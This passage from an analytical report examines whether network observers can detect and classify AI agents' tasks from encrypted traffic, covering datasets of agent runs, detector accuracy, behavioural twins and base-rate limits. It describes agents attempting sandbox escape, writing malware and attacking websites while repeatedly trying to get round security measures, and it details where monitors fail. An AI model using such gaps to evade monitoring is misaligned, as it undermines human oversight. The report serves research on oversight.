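The researchers also tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they used. They linked each GPT to work activities in O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and calculated which groups of occupations it suited best. Someone who used a medical GPT and a literature search tool, for example, would score highly for medical work.

The first test of the method used simulated users. One language model generated a working day for each occupation, and another chose five GPTs that would help with it. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations well suited to AI, the correct group was among the method's top three guesses 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% when the test included all 923 occupations.

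They then surveyed 49 people, who picked the GPTs they would be likely to use at work and ranked their top five. The researchers call this a real-user setting, but they didn't record these people's traffic. Instead, they added errors to the survey answers at the rate they had measured for AgentPrint. The correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

The 69.1% is also hardly better than the 67.3% that someone would get by naming the same three groups every time, because 33 of the 49 people were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers. The method's first guess is better evidence, since it was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for always guessing "manager". The GPTs people use are evidently related to their jobs, but nobody has shown that an observer can infer a person's occupation from their encrypted traffic.

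### Teams of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, and each agent makes its own model calls. Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether an observer could identify the type of task from those calls. They used ten types: bargaining, research, coding, database work, bug fixing, software issues, report writing, clinical reasoning, contract analysis and debate. Each type had 15 tasks, and teams of two to five agents attempted each task up to 15 times.

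The teams were organised either as a star, where a central planner assigned the work and combined the results, or as a graph, where every agent could communicate with every other. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model but not the messages between agents. All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own machine, so differences between models couldn't affect the results.

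| Traffic the classifier used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 features, all agents | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Workflow features only, all agents | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| One agent visible | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four agents visible | 84.3% | 85.9% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A higher figure, "up to 90.7%", appears only in the abstract and introduction, and none of the experiments described in the paper produces it. The size of the dataset also varies. Pouryousef and colleagues count 2,838 runs in the abstract and introduction, but 4,070 successful runs in the methods section, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. They don't explain either difference, though some of the numbers may come from an earlier version of the experiment. The 85% and 86% figures are the ones to rely on, because the paper describes how the researchers obtained them.

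The workflow features cover timing, idle periods, and the number and order of bursts, but not packet sizes or data volumes. They come closest to measuring the rhythm of the loop, and on their own they were enough to identify the task a little over half the time. The rest of the accuracy came from packet sizes and data volumes. In both patterns, the most useful single feature was the size of the bursts that agents sent to the model.

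That feature may make the result look better than it is. In their test of prompt categories, the same researchers preferred the result that left out the requests, but here they kept the requests in. Most of the ten task types also came from different benchmarks, each with its own style and length of prompt. Contract analysis requires contract text, for example, while a debate motion can be a single sentence. The classifier may partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart, and it might do worse on contracts and debates from another source.

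An observer could identify the team's task from one agent's traffic in two thirds of the graph runs and over three quarters of the star runs, presumably because each agent's requests contain much of the shared task. This matters if the agents run in different places, since an internet provider might then see only one agent's traffic.

Changing the coordination pattern hurt the classifiers much more. In this comparison, which kept the tasks and the model the same, classifiers averaged 83.0% when trained and tested on the same pattern, but 52.0% when trained on one pattern and tested on the other. A developer who reorganised a team of agents for ordinary engineering reasons could therefore make an observer's training data much less useful.

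## How much of an agent's task can be read from its traffic?

An observer can often tell roughly what kind of work an agent is doing, but can seldom follow it step by step. Harmful work is easiest to recognise when it consists of network activity, such as an attack on a website, and harder when the harm lies in the text the agent writes. Most of the evidence comes from ANT, the dataset by Li and colleagues, which records complete runs of widely used coding agents, mostly using large commercial models.

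### The recorded runs

Li and colleagues gave the agents 20 tasks, 17 legitimate and three harmful, mostly adapted from public benchmarks. They grouped the tasks into five scenarios. The averages in the table are calculated from their totals.

| Scenario | Example | Runs | Steps per run | Flows per run | Traffic per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on code and data | Fixing a bug and running the tests | 516 | 17 | 40 | 65 MB |
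| Answering general questions | Combining facts from several web pages | 1,014 | 9 | 88 | 16 MB |
| Assessing scientific evidence | Checking a claim against research papers | 853 | 6 | 50 | 10 MB |
| Operating applications | Shopping or posting on a forum in a browser | 315 | 24 | 219 | 47 MB |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Attacking a vulnerable website | 416 | 23 | 132 | 74 MB |

The agents were Claude Code with one of three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiMo-V2-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6), Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and Qwen Code with Qwen3.6-Plus. Each run had its own virtual network, so the recording contained no other program's traffic. An observer of a home or office connection would first have to separate the agent's traffic from other traffic.

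To label the traffic, the researchers had to know what the agent was doing when each packet passed. The agent's session log gave the time of every model call and tool call, and a packet recorder running alongside it gave the time of every packet. If step k begins at time sₖ, a packet recorded at time t belongs to that step when

sₖ ≤ t < sₖ₊₁

The agent may use the same connection to the model throughout the run, so this rule can cut one long connection into several pieces. If a download continues after the next step has begun, the rule also assigns the late packets to the wrong step.

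A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then read the logs and named each step. In one run on a question-answering task, the steps were task initialisation, web search, web fetch, web search and answer synthesis. In a run against a vulnerable website, they were task instruction, reconnaissance of the application, a search for its API endpoints, SQL injection (an attack that slips database commands into a website's input) and answer synthesis. The model produced 3,295 different names, which the researchers merged into 47 groups with similar meanings.

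### Searching the web and fetching a page

An observer's view of a task depends on which machine carries out each tool call, and the agent's developer decides that. Claude Code leaves web searches to the model company's servers but fetches pages itself, so in the question-answering run, only the fetch between the two searches would have exposed a website to the user's internet provider. An agent that searched from the user's machine could have exposed the search engine as well.

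Li and colleagues masked the IP addresses in their tests, so the classifiers had to tell a search from a fetch by the sizes, directions and times of the packets. The classifiers for single steps also appear to have used only TCP packets, which would leave out ordinary DNS lookups. A real observer would have both the addresses and the lookups, and would probably tell searches from fetches more easily.

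### Recognising the kind of work

In the scenario test, 13 classifiers each assigned 209 runs to the five scenarios, with accuracies from 43.1% to 72.7%. Always answering "general questions" would be 34% accurate, because 72 of the runs belonged to that scenario. The best classifier was NetMamba, which was designed for encrypted traffic in general rather than for websites.

In many of their errors, the classifiers confused general questions with scientific evidence. Across all the classifiers, 35.1% of the evidence runs were labelled as general questions, and 22.8% of the general questions were labelled as evidence. In both scenarios the agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and searching is its most common step. The scenarios differ mainly in content, namely whether the subject is science. The traffic did differ somewhat, as flows in the evidence runs lasted 59.5% longer on average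 and contained 37.4% more packets, but the classifiers didn't use this reliably.

Li and colleagues then retrained the eight website classifiers on parts of the traffic to see where the information came from.

| Traffic the classifiers received | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model calls only | 5.56 points higher than with all traffic |
| Everything except model calls | 4.31 points lower than with all traffic |

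Surprisingly, the classifiers did better with less traffic. The researchers attribute this to the strong signal in model calls, which is easier to pick up in isolation. The classifiers' input limits may be another reason. Seven of the eight read at most the first 3,000 to 10,000 packets of a run, but an average run of 33 MB would fill about 22,000 packets of 1,500 bytes. With web pages and other downloads removed, the same limit would cover model calls from later in the task. If the limits are the cause, a classifier that could read whole runs might gain less from the removal, or nothing.

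The traffic without model calls was still informative, with accuracies between 0.392 and 0.627. So an observer that can see the tools' traffic but not the model calls may still learn something about the agent's work.

Some steps revealed more about the task than others. When the researchers deleted the traffic of one step typical of the task, average accuracy fell by 6.95 percentage points, compared with 3.77 points when they deleted a less typical step.

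They also used the logs to measure how closely the steps relate to the task, without involving any traffic. Let Z be the group that a randomly chosen step belongs to, Y the scenario, T the task and E the individual run. For a given agent, the information that one step provides about which run it came from splits into three parts:

I(Z; E) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; T | Y) + I(Z; E | T)

One correctly identified step reveals 0.77 bits about the scenario, 0.50 about the task within the scenario and 0.93 about the run within the task, or 2.21 bits in total. Choosing among five equally likely scenarios takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so one step provides about a third of the information needed to identify the scenario. A typical run has 13 steps, which reveal overlapping information, but an observer who could identify them all would probably recognise the scenario in most cases. The order of the steps also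 adds some information. Tasks in the same scenario had more similar sequences than tasks in different scenarios, and most of this extra similarity disappeared when the researchers shuffled the steps within each run.

The largest part, 0.93 bits, comes from differences between runs of the same task. Short runs exaggerate this figure, since a run of six steps can include at most six of the 47 groups. Even so, it suggests that an agent can do the same task in quite different ways, which makes any fixed fingerprint of a task less reliable than that of a web page.

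### Recognising a single step

The eight website classifiers weren't good at identifying steps. They sorted 2,101 pieces of traffic into the 47 groups with accuracies between 0.355 and 0.462. A classifier that always predicted "search" would have scored 0.251.

The ten largest groups contained 72% of the test pieces but accounted for 91% to 96% of each classifier's correct answers. The best classifier gave about 970 correct answers, of which at most 84 can have come from the other 37 groups. Those groups contained 579 pieces, so it missed at least 85% of them.

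The rare groups include some that a security team would care about most. The test set contained five exploit attempts, two attempts to bypass a restriction and two tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. These are too few examples to estimate a detection rate. SQL injection was better represented, with 50 examples.

The labels are part of the difficulty. The 47 groups include separate ones for querying, probing and inspecting an API, and they are poorly separated, scoring 0.157 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means clearly separate. When the researchers repeated the procedure from different random starting points, the results agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is the level of chance. DeepSeek also used the surrounding task to name each step, so it could have called a request "endpoint enumeration" in an attack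 and an ordinary query elsewhere, though the packets were much the same. The researchers revised the labels with AI assistance until a check of 2,000 samples found no substantial errors, but even correct labels can describe differences that don't appear in the traffic.

The researchers used the session logs to split the traffic into steps before giving it to the classifiers, which made the test easier than real observation in one important respect. An internet provider doesn't have those logs, so it would have to work out where each step began before trying to identify it.

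Many steps also happen entirely on the user's machine. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, found that Claude and Codex both used the tool that runs commands most often, followed by file operations such as reading and editing. The three most common tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's tool calls and 95% of Codex's. Some commands use the network, for example to install a software package, but reading or editing a local file doesn't. About 70% of Claude's tool calls finished in less than a second. An observer sees such a call as a brief pause between two model calls, and the network or the model's server can easily cause a pause of the same length.

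### Recognising harmful runs

The three harmful tasks were writing code for known attack techniques, trying to escape from a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code), and breaking into OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web application for security training. The dataset does not include runs in which the agent simply refused to write attack code.

Accuracy is misleading here because only 20 of the 209 test runs were harmful, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 90.4% accurate. The five classifiers designed for encrypted traffic in general each found between four and six of the 20 harmful runs and raised no false alarms.

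Four of those five (YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer) detected nearly all the attacks on Juice Shop and none of the malicious code generation or sandbox escapes. Each found five or six runs, so the test set must have contained about six attacks on Juice Shop and about 14 runs of the other two kinds.

An agent attacking a website scans it for weak points and then sends one hostile request after another, so the sizes and timing of its traffic differ from those of someone reading a page. When an agent writes malware, it calls the model and saves a file, just as it does when it writes a backup program, and encryption hides the harmful code. An attempt to escape from a sandbox runs as code on the local machine, so the network again carries little more than model calls.

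But some of the website classifiers did relatively well on all three tasks. Tik-Tok, which uses the timing and direction of packets, misclassified only four of the 209 runs, so it must have found at least 16 of the harmful ones, including at least ten of the 14 or so that weren't attacks on a website. Li and colleagues suggest that the harmful coding runs differed from ordinary ones because the agent repeatedly tried to get round security measures, making additional model calls and changing strategy.

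The way the classifiers combine evidence may explain why only some of them detected this. The four that failed classify each flow separately, then average the results or take a majority vote. If every flow looks like normal coding, the combined result is normal coding, even if the sequence of flows is strange. The website classifiers read the packets of a run as one series, so they can detect a pattern that spans several flows.

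A less encouraging explanation is that the classifiers recognised the assignments rather than the harm. The researchers divided the runs of each task at random between training and testing, so every harmful test run came from a task that was also in the training data. The dataset's 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct assignments, an average of nearly five runs each, so many test runs probably had a near-copy in the training data. All the website attacks targeted Juice Shop, and a classifier could detect them by learning the sizes of that site's pages, without learning anything about attacks. Several classifiers also received only the beginning of each run. Deep Fingerprinting, which caught 17 of the harmful runs, received at most 5,000 packets per run. An average harmful run would fill nearly 50,000, although a few very large runs may account for much of that average.

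The local test environment could have provided another clue. For ethical reasons, the researchers ran the attacks in isolated containers on their servers and used simulated services for legitimate tasks that changed data, such as sending an email. A simulated service on the same machine answers faster than a real one on the internet, so a classifier that uses timing could learn to associate short delays with certain tasks. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Deep Fingerprinting uses only packet direction.

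With only 20 harmful runs, even an unbiased test would be imprecise. If a detector finds 17 of the 20, the standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 62% to 97%. Estimates for individual tasks are even less precise. One missed attack on Juice Shop changes the detection rate for that task by about 17 percentage points. Working out what such error rates would mean across a large network requires much more precise estimates.

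### Harm in the behaviour and harm in the content

As the three harmful tasks illustrate, some of the harm agents can do consists of communicating with other machines, while the rest lies in the content of a text or program, or in what happens to files on one computer.

| What the agent does | What an observer of the network may notice | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a website | A long series of unusual requests to one site | The commands, and whether the owner agreed to the test |
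| Sends stolen files to an outsider | An upload to an unfamiliar address | What the files contain |
| Writes malware | Model calls, perhaps with more retries than usual | What the program does |
| Deletes files on the user's computer | Model calls | The deletion |

Even harm in the first two rows may not look harmful. Companies pay specialists to attack their websites, and traffic from an authorised test can be identical to traffic from a criminal attack. ANT's legitimate tasks include no authorised security testing, so its classifiers never had to tell the two apart.

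Uploads cause a similar problem. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for malicious code hidden in agents' tools. They chose 29 attack techniques that are visible in network traffic and inserted them into working tools. The detector reads a list of network events and the contents of web requests, which a proxy on the machine decrypts. With decryption, it wrongly flagged 2.2% of the benign tools. That rose to 89.6% without decryption, because the detector often mistook ordinary encrypted agent traffic for data theft.

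Without decryption, the detector still had an F1 score of 0.977, but roughly 95% of the test cases were malicious, and another system in the same comparison scored 0.974 by flagging everything. The result doesn't prove that encrypted traffic is useless for finding stolen data, since a detector built for encrypted traffic might do better. But it shows how closely an agent's normal work can resemble theft, because a coding agent that uploads a long history to its model is sending a company's files to an outside server.

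Harmful content can affect traffic indirectly, through the model's response. When Pouryousef and colleagues tested prompt categories, their classifiers recognised 71% of the responses to adversarial requests, a much larger share than for code. Short refusals could be one reason, though the researchers didn't test this. ANT removed the runs that contained only refusals, so refusals couldn't have helped its classifiers in the same way. A refusal also shows only that someone made a harmful request. If the model complies, which is more worrying, its answer may look like any other program.

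### New tasks and new agents

A security team would want a detector to recognise harmful tasks it hadn't seen, performed by agents it hadn't been trained on. ANT's random split doesn't test either ability, because the known tasks and presumably all five combinations of agent and model appear in both the training and test sets.

In research on other kinds of encrypted traffic, *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) warns that classifiers can rely on header values specific to one host, session or collection environment and unrelated to the activity, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) found that removing server names or other strong identifiers consistently lowered classifiers' accuracy on six datasets. Masking the addresses in ANT was therefore a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't remove every shortcut. The recordings came from two cloud servers, one of them overseas, with different operating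 systems. If the tasks weren't evenly divided between the servers, a classifier could partly learn to recognise the server.

The closest independent comparison is the multi-agent test by Pouryousef and colleagues. Its classifiers did better with ten task types than any classifier did with ANT's five scenarios, though distinctive prompts may have helped them. The test was stricter in one way, since it never divided the runs of a task between the training and test data. Accuracy fell sharply when the agents coordinated differently, which is another reason not to expect ANT's results to carry over to unfamiliar agents. AgentPrint, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, addresses a different question, because it identifies which agent someone is using and only broadly what the agent is doing.

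Canale and Soulis say that having to train a model for each agent and each provider is among the main burdens of traffic analysis. Collecting all the recordings in ANT cost $2,176.50, which a company or government agency could easily afford to repeat. It might have to do so often, because an update to the agent's software can change how much data the agent sends and which machine does its searching.

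## Can traffic separate an agent from a script or a person?

Even if an observer knows that a machine is calling a model, the caller could be an agent, a script or a person. An observer who doesn't know this can use only the timing and size of the traffic, and the published experiments don't show that these are enough to identify an agent.

### Four possible signs

Regular intervals are the most familiar sign of software. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A scheduler woke each agent every 20 minutes, and each had about 400 sessions in a week. At that pace, 400 sessions span about 133 of the week's 168 hours, so the agents were almost certainly active at night too, which is another sign that no person is typing.

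Reaction time is a third signal. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that attracts attackers and times their replies. In tests before launch, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. But in most of the attacks after launch, replies also came within 1.7 seconds, so reaction time distinguished machines from people but not agents from ordinary bots.

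The remaining sign is alternation between a model's address and other sites, which follows from the agent loop. All four have exceptions in both directions:

| Sign | Agents that lack it | Other traffic that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | One that a person starts by hand | Update checks, backups |
| Activity day and night | A coding agent that runs in office hours | Security cameras, servers |
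| Fast reactions | One that waits for approval or reasons at length | Most scripts |
| Alternation between a model and other sites | One that works only on local files | A person who chats and browses in turn |

### Measuring regularity

An observer can test for regular intervals with ordinary flow records, because they include the time at which each flow started. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) takes the gaps between successive start times,

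dᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

and treats a low standard deviation as a sign of regularity. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gap gives the coefficient of variation, which allows a comparison between a program that connects every minute and one that connects every four hours. Here are three invented programs:

| Program | Gaps in seconds | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
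| Scheduled check | 60, 61, 59, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Script that connects twice a minute | 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Agent | 12, 20, 8, 150, 30, 140 | 60 | 61 | 1.01 |

The script in the middle row scores as fairly irregular, although it repeats itself exactly every minute. Autocorrelation catches this by comparing the series with a copy of itself shifted in time. Divide the script's first three minutes into ten-second slots and write 1 for each slot in which it connects:

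110000 110000 110000

If xⱼ is the value in slot j and x̄ is the average, the autocorrelation for a shift of k slots is

r(k) = average of (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ₊ₖ − x̄) / variance of x

where the average covers the slots in which the two copies overlap. A shift of six slots, or one minute, gives r = 1, a perfect match. A shift of three slots gives −0.5. Fourier analysis looks for the same kind of repetition by measuring how strongly each frequency is present in the series.

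### What the tests achieve against malware

Security researchers developed these tests for malware that contacts its operator at intervals for orders. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) compares the distribution of gaps between a program's connections with the distribution for perfectly regular connections, which allows for outliers and small random delays. It combines the result with other evidence, such as the age of the domain. On simulated attacks, the system had a "true detection rate" of 98.33% and a false detection rate of 1.67%, which are probably the shares of alarms that were right and wrong, since they add up to 100%. It missed 6.25% of the attacks. Real logs from a large company were harder to work with, partly because computers' addresses kept changing and nobody had a list of the actual infections.

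Attackers can add random delays to their malware's check-ins. *MORTON* (2020) groups DNS queries into one-hour windows, which lets it tolerate delays of up to 30 minutes in malware that checks in every two to 12 hours. Detecting check-ins with completely random timing was still an unsolved problem in 2014.

The larger difficulty is that innocent software also sends traffic at regular intervals. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 500,000 domain names a day, of which over 15,000 received regular traffic. Its system ranked these by other evidence and passed an average of ten cases a day to human analysts. *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) needed eight filtering steps to remove legitimate check-ins, such as those for software updates, from a company's web traffic. Regularity can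 therefore shorten the list of candidates, but the observer needs other information about the destination to decide.

### Why agents keep poor time

A scheduled script follows a clock. If it runs every P seconds, run n starts at nP plus a small error, and a late run doesn't delay the next one. An agent working on a task has no such clock. Its next model call has to wait for the current reply and then for the tool, so the gap after call k is

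Dₖ = Mₖ + Tₖ

where M is the model's time and T the tool's. Both vary a great deal, and each delay pushes back every later call. If the gaps vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the start of the call 25 steps later has a standard deviation of √25 × 20, or 100 seconds. A scheduled script would still be within a second or so of its timetable.

This makes it easier to tell an agent from a scheduled script, but not from every script. A backup program that copies one file after another also waits for each to finish, and its gaps vary with file size.

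An agent with a scheduler combines the two patterns. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that OpenClaw, the open-source software behind most of Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent then downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook and works through it, but doesn't always post.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the coefficient of variation to estimate how many agents acted on their own. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and were classified as autonomous, while 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li took as a sign that people were prompting them. But as Li acknowledges, an agent that wakes on schedule and posts only when it finds something interesting would also post irregularly.

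Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every operator had to log their agent back in. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the shutdown, which suggests their operators were paying closer attention. But a single long gap can distort the measure. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours has a coefficient of about 1.5, well inside Li's range for human influence. An observer on the agent's network would have better data than Li's, because the download and the model call happen at every wake-up, whether or not the agent posts.

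### Agents, people and crawlers on one website

The most direct comparison of agents, people and scripts is *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which recorded visits to a purpose-built website with seven test pages. Six web agents and three crawlers, which are scripts that follow links, made 30 visits each, and people made 30 in total. A classifier that used only the timing of requests distinguished these ten types of visitor with 85.7% accuracy.

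| Visitor | F1 score from timing alone |
|---|---|
| Three crawlers | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| People | 0.54 |

The crawlers were the easiest to recognise and the people were the hardest. The crawlers may have had distinctive timing partly because they roamed the site freely, while the agents and people were told to visit each page once. The agents shared no rhythm that an observer could look for. Claude was fast and consistent, Gemini was slow and even, and ChatGPT sent short bursts between long pauses, with seven of its 30 visits lasting around 700 seconds. The timing classifier's average F1 score was only about 0.3 after the first few requests, so it needed most of a visit to work.

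Adding mouse movements and keystrokes raised accuracy to 100%, but only the website can record those. A classifier using TLS and connection settings, some of which an observer on the network can also see, recognised people with an F1 score of 0.966. But the participants all used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal the traffic's source, the score fell to 0.836.

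Other research suggests that such differences come from the tools an agent uses rather than from its use of a model. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that a website could still detect browser agents when they replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements, because the automation software carried out their actions through program commands. An ordinary script using the same software would presumably leave the same trace. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) warns that scripts can use agents' tools to pose as agents, and says it is still unclear whether agents have patterns distinct from those of people and traditional bots.

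### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis turn this suspicion into a general argument. They describe a running program p by two sets of features,

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β is its behaviour, including its processes and the number, timing and volume of its connections, and ι is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

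Suppose an agent keeps a connection open to a model and passes commands to a shell. An ordinary automation script could behave the same way while connected to an index of software packages instead of a model. A detector that relies only on behaviour must classify both the same way, so it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the script.

The logic is sound, and Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how many real programs are twins or near-twins of agents. Canale and Soulis argue that near-twins are common on developers' computers, where installing a package or building a program also mixes encrypted downloads with shell commands. They conclude that detection requires knowing which service a program communicates with, and then checking whether the program also acts on the machine.

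### The test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tested this on a Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that aren't agents (such as a program that calls a model but has no tools) and nine benign workloads. Three benign workloads were twins that ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted a Python package index, a JavaScript package registry and a Microsoft service. The other six were developer tasks such as downloading and building software.

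Each trial lasted about half a minute, and the researchers ran the whole set five times with a standard user's rights and five times as an administrator. They compared their own program, Agent Detector, with a list of known AI programs and two behavioural rules. One rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broader rule flagged any program that did so. These are the majority results for the standard user:

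| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other benign workloads flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the trials, the any-program rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows' own file manager on the same laptop.

The perfect score in the last row overstates how well Agent Detector works. The program found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing earlier versions fail on some of the same cases. It also missed three agents in a separate set of harder tests: one that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine.

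The twins' result was certain because the rules didn't use the only thing that differed between them. More importantly, the synthetic agents contacted real services every few seconds with an invalid key, so those that called a model company received an error message instead of a streamed reply. The trials therefore show that the structure of processes and connections can't separate an agent from its twin, but they can't show whether the timing and size of real model traffic could.

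### The limits of a periodic scan

Two further experiments measured how long an agent stays visible to Agent Detector, which normally scans a computer once an hour. The program identifies services behind a shared content-delivery network by the names that Windows has recently looked up. Canale and Soulis kept connections open to four such services and scanned every 15 seconds. The program could identify OpenAI for at most a minute and the other three for two to five minutes, after which the name was gone even though the connection was still open. Connections to Anthropic don't have this problem because they go to its reserved address range.

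The other experiment used an agent that called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector detected the agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments, or 37.5%. With so few scans, the true rate could be anywhere between 23% and 54%.

All of this evidence comes from the computer itself. An internet provider that records traffic continuously wouldn't miss an agent between scans, and it could save each DNS answer indefinitely. But it can't see which program opened a connection or whether that program started a shell. Agent Detector needed evidence of a shell to identify the agents that used services behind shared networks, because the connection alone gave only low confidence.

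Without the shell, the service's name distinguishes an agent from a client that looks the same at the package index, but not from a simple script that calls the same model. The provider would have to tell the agent and the script apart by the timing and size of their traffic, which are behavioural features under Canale and Soulis' definition.

### The case for recognising the rhythm

Those features may be more distinctive than the structural rules suggest. A package index usually returns a file as fast as the connection allows, whereas a model streams text of unpredictable length at a pace that depends partly on the content. Many agents then send a larger request.

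Canale and Soulis accept that their argument doesn't rule this out. They say a better detector could use the streaming pattern and the link between the end of a model's reply and the agent's next command. If no real non-AI service produces that combination, then no other traffic exactly matches an agent's, and the argument, though valid, applies to no real case.

Traffic that doesn't come from an agent can show any one of these features, but it should show all of them in the right order much less often. That expectation is reasonable, but AgentPrint and Li and colleagues didn't test it, because their classifiers never had to reject a program that wasn't using a model.

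### An experiment that would decide

Canale and Soulis leave for future work a detector that uses timing and volume, tested on real agents against real automation. To settle the question for an internet provider, researchers would have to record the traffic at a router, with names and addresses hidden, from four groups:

- real agents from several companies, working on varied tasks
- scripts that call the same models without a loop or tools
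- people who use the same models through a chat window while they browse
- software that doesn't use AI, including updates, builds, remote terminals and live transcripts

The last group should also include deliberate twins, which are programs built to produce the same traffic as an agent. They would send growing requests to a server that streams back database records at a model's pace. If a classifier mistook these programs for agents but almost nothing else in the group, that would suggest twins are possible but rare in practice.

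The test would have to use agents, scripts and services that were absent from the training data. The researchers would compare three versions of the detector: one given only the service's name, one given only the rhythm and size of the traffic, and one given both. Canale and Soulis' conclusion that the inference must depend on identity would be wrong for network traffic if the version without names rarely flagged unfamiliar software, and right if that version flagged a lot of it and the version with names didn't.

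The sample of benign traffic would also have to be large. Canale and Soulis had nine benign workloads, but showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent benign recordings without a false alarm.

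## Would detection work across a whole provider or country?

An internet provider could probably tell which customers contact well-known model services, even from the sparse records that large networks keep. Identifying the few agents doing something harmful is much harder, because on a network of that size even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

### The base-rate calculation

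Bayes' rule gives the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the share of all sessions that are harmful and set off an alarm. The bottom is that share plus the share of all sessions that are harmless but still set off an alarm.

When Li and colleagues tested classifiers on ANT, their dataset of agent traffic, Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.011. Suppose that one agent session in 10,000 on a national network is harmful. (The real figure could be much higher or lower.) The precision is then

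0.85 × 0.0001 / (0.85 × 0.0001 + 0.011 × 0.9999) = 0.0077

so about 0.8% of the alarms would be correct. In a country with 10 million agent sessions a day, 1,000 would be harmful. The classifier would find 850 of them and flag about 110,000 innocent sessions as well. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each alarm, the work would occupy around 2,300 people full time.

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half the alarms would be correct, assuming the same recall.

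| Harmful sessions | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 9.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1.3 | 0.86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | 13 | 0.085% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 129 | 0.0085% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 12,900 | 0.000085% |

ANT's test set is close to the first row, which is why the classifier looked so good there. With one harmful session in 10,000, the limit would be one false alarm in about 11,800 innocent sessions, a rate roughly 130 times lower than the one the classifier achieved.

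ANT is too small to show whether any classifier is that accurate. Deep Fingerprinting raised two false alarms in 189 benign runs, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.8%, and its precision in this example anywhere from 6% down to 0.2%. Five other classifiers raised none, but this shows only, with 95% confidence, that their false-positive rates are below about 1.6%, and a rate near that limit would still be far too high. McDonald and Bar Or's projections for one conversation in 10,000 have the same weakness.

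Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.0085% would take about 35,000 benign recordings with no false alarms. At ANT's average cost of 70 cents per run, these would cost around $25,000, which is affordable, but it would be difficult to make them representative of what millions of customers do.

A provider could also wait for a second alarm before acting. Suppose one customer in 10,000 runs harmful sessions, and the provider investigates only customers who set off alarms in two sessions out of two. If the classifier's errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.011², or 0.012%, while recall falls only to 0.72, and precision rises to 37%. But errors about the same customer are unlikely to be independent, because someone who tests websites' security for a living, for example, may set off the alarm every working day.

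### What a large network keeps

The calculation so far assumes that the provider records every session in full. Storing every packet from millions of lines would be very expensive, so large networks normally keep flow records instead, and their routers often compute these from a sample of the packets.

If a router samples one packet in s at random, the chance that an exchange of n packets leaves any trace in the records is

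P = 1 − (1 − 1/s)ⁿ

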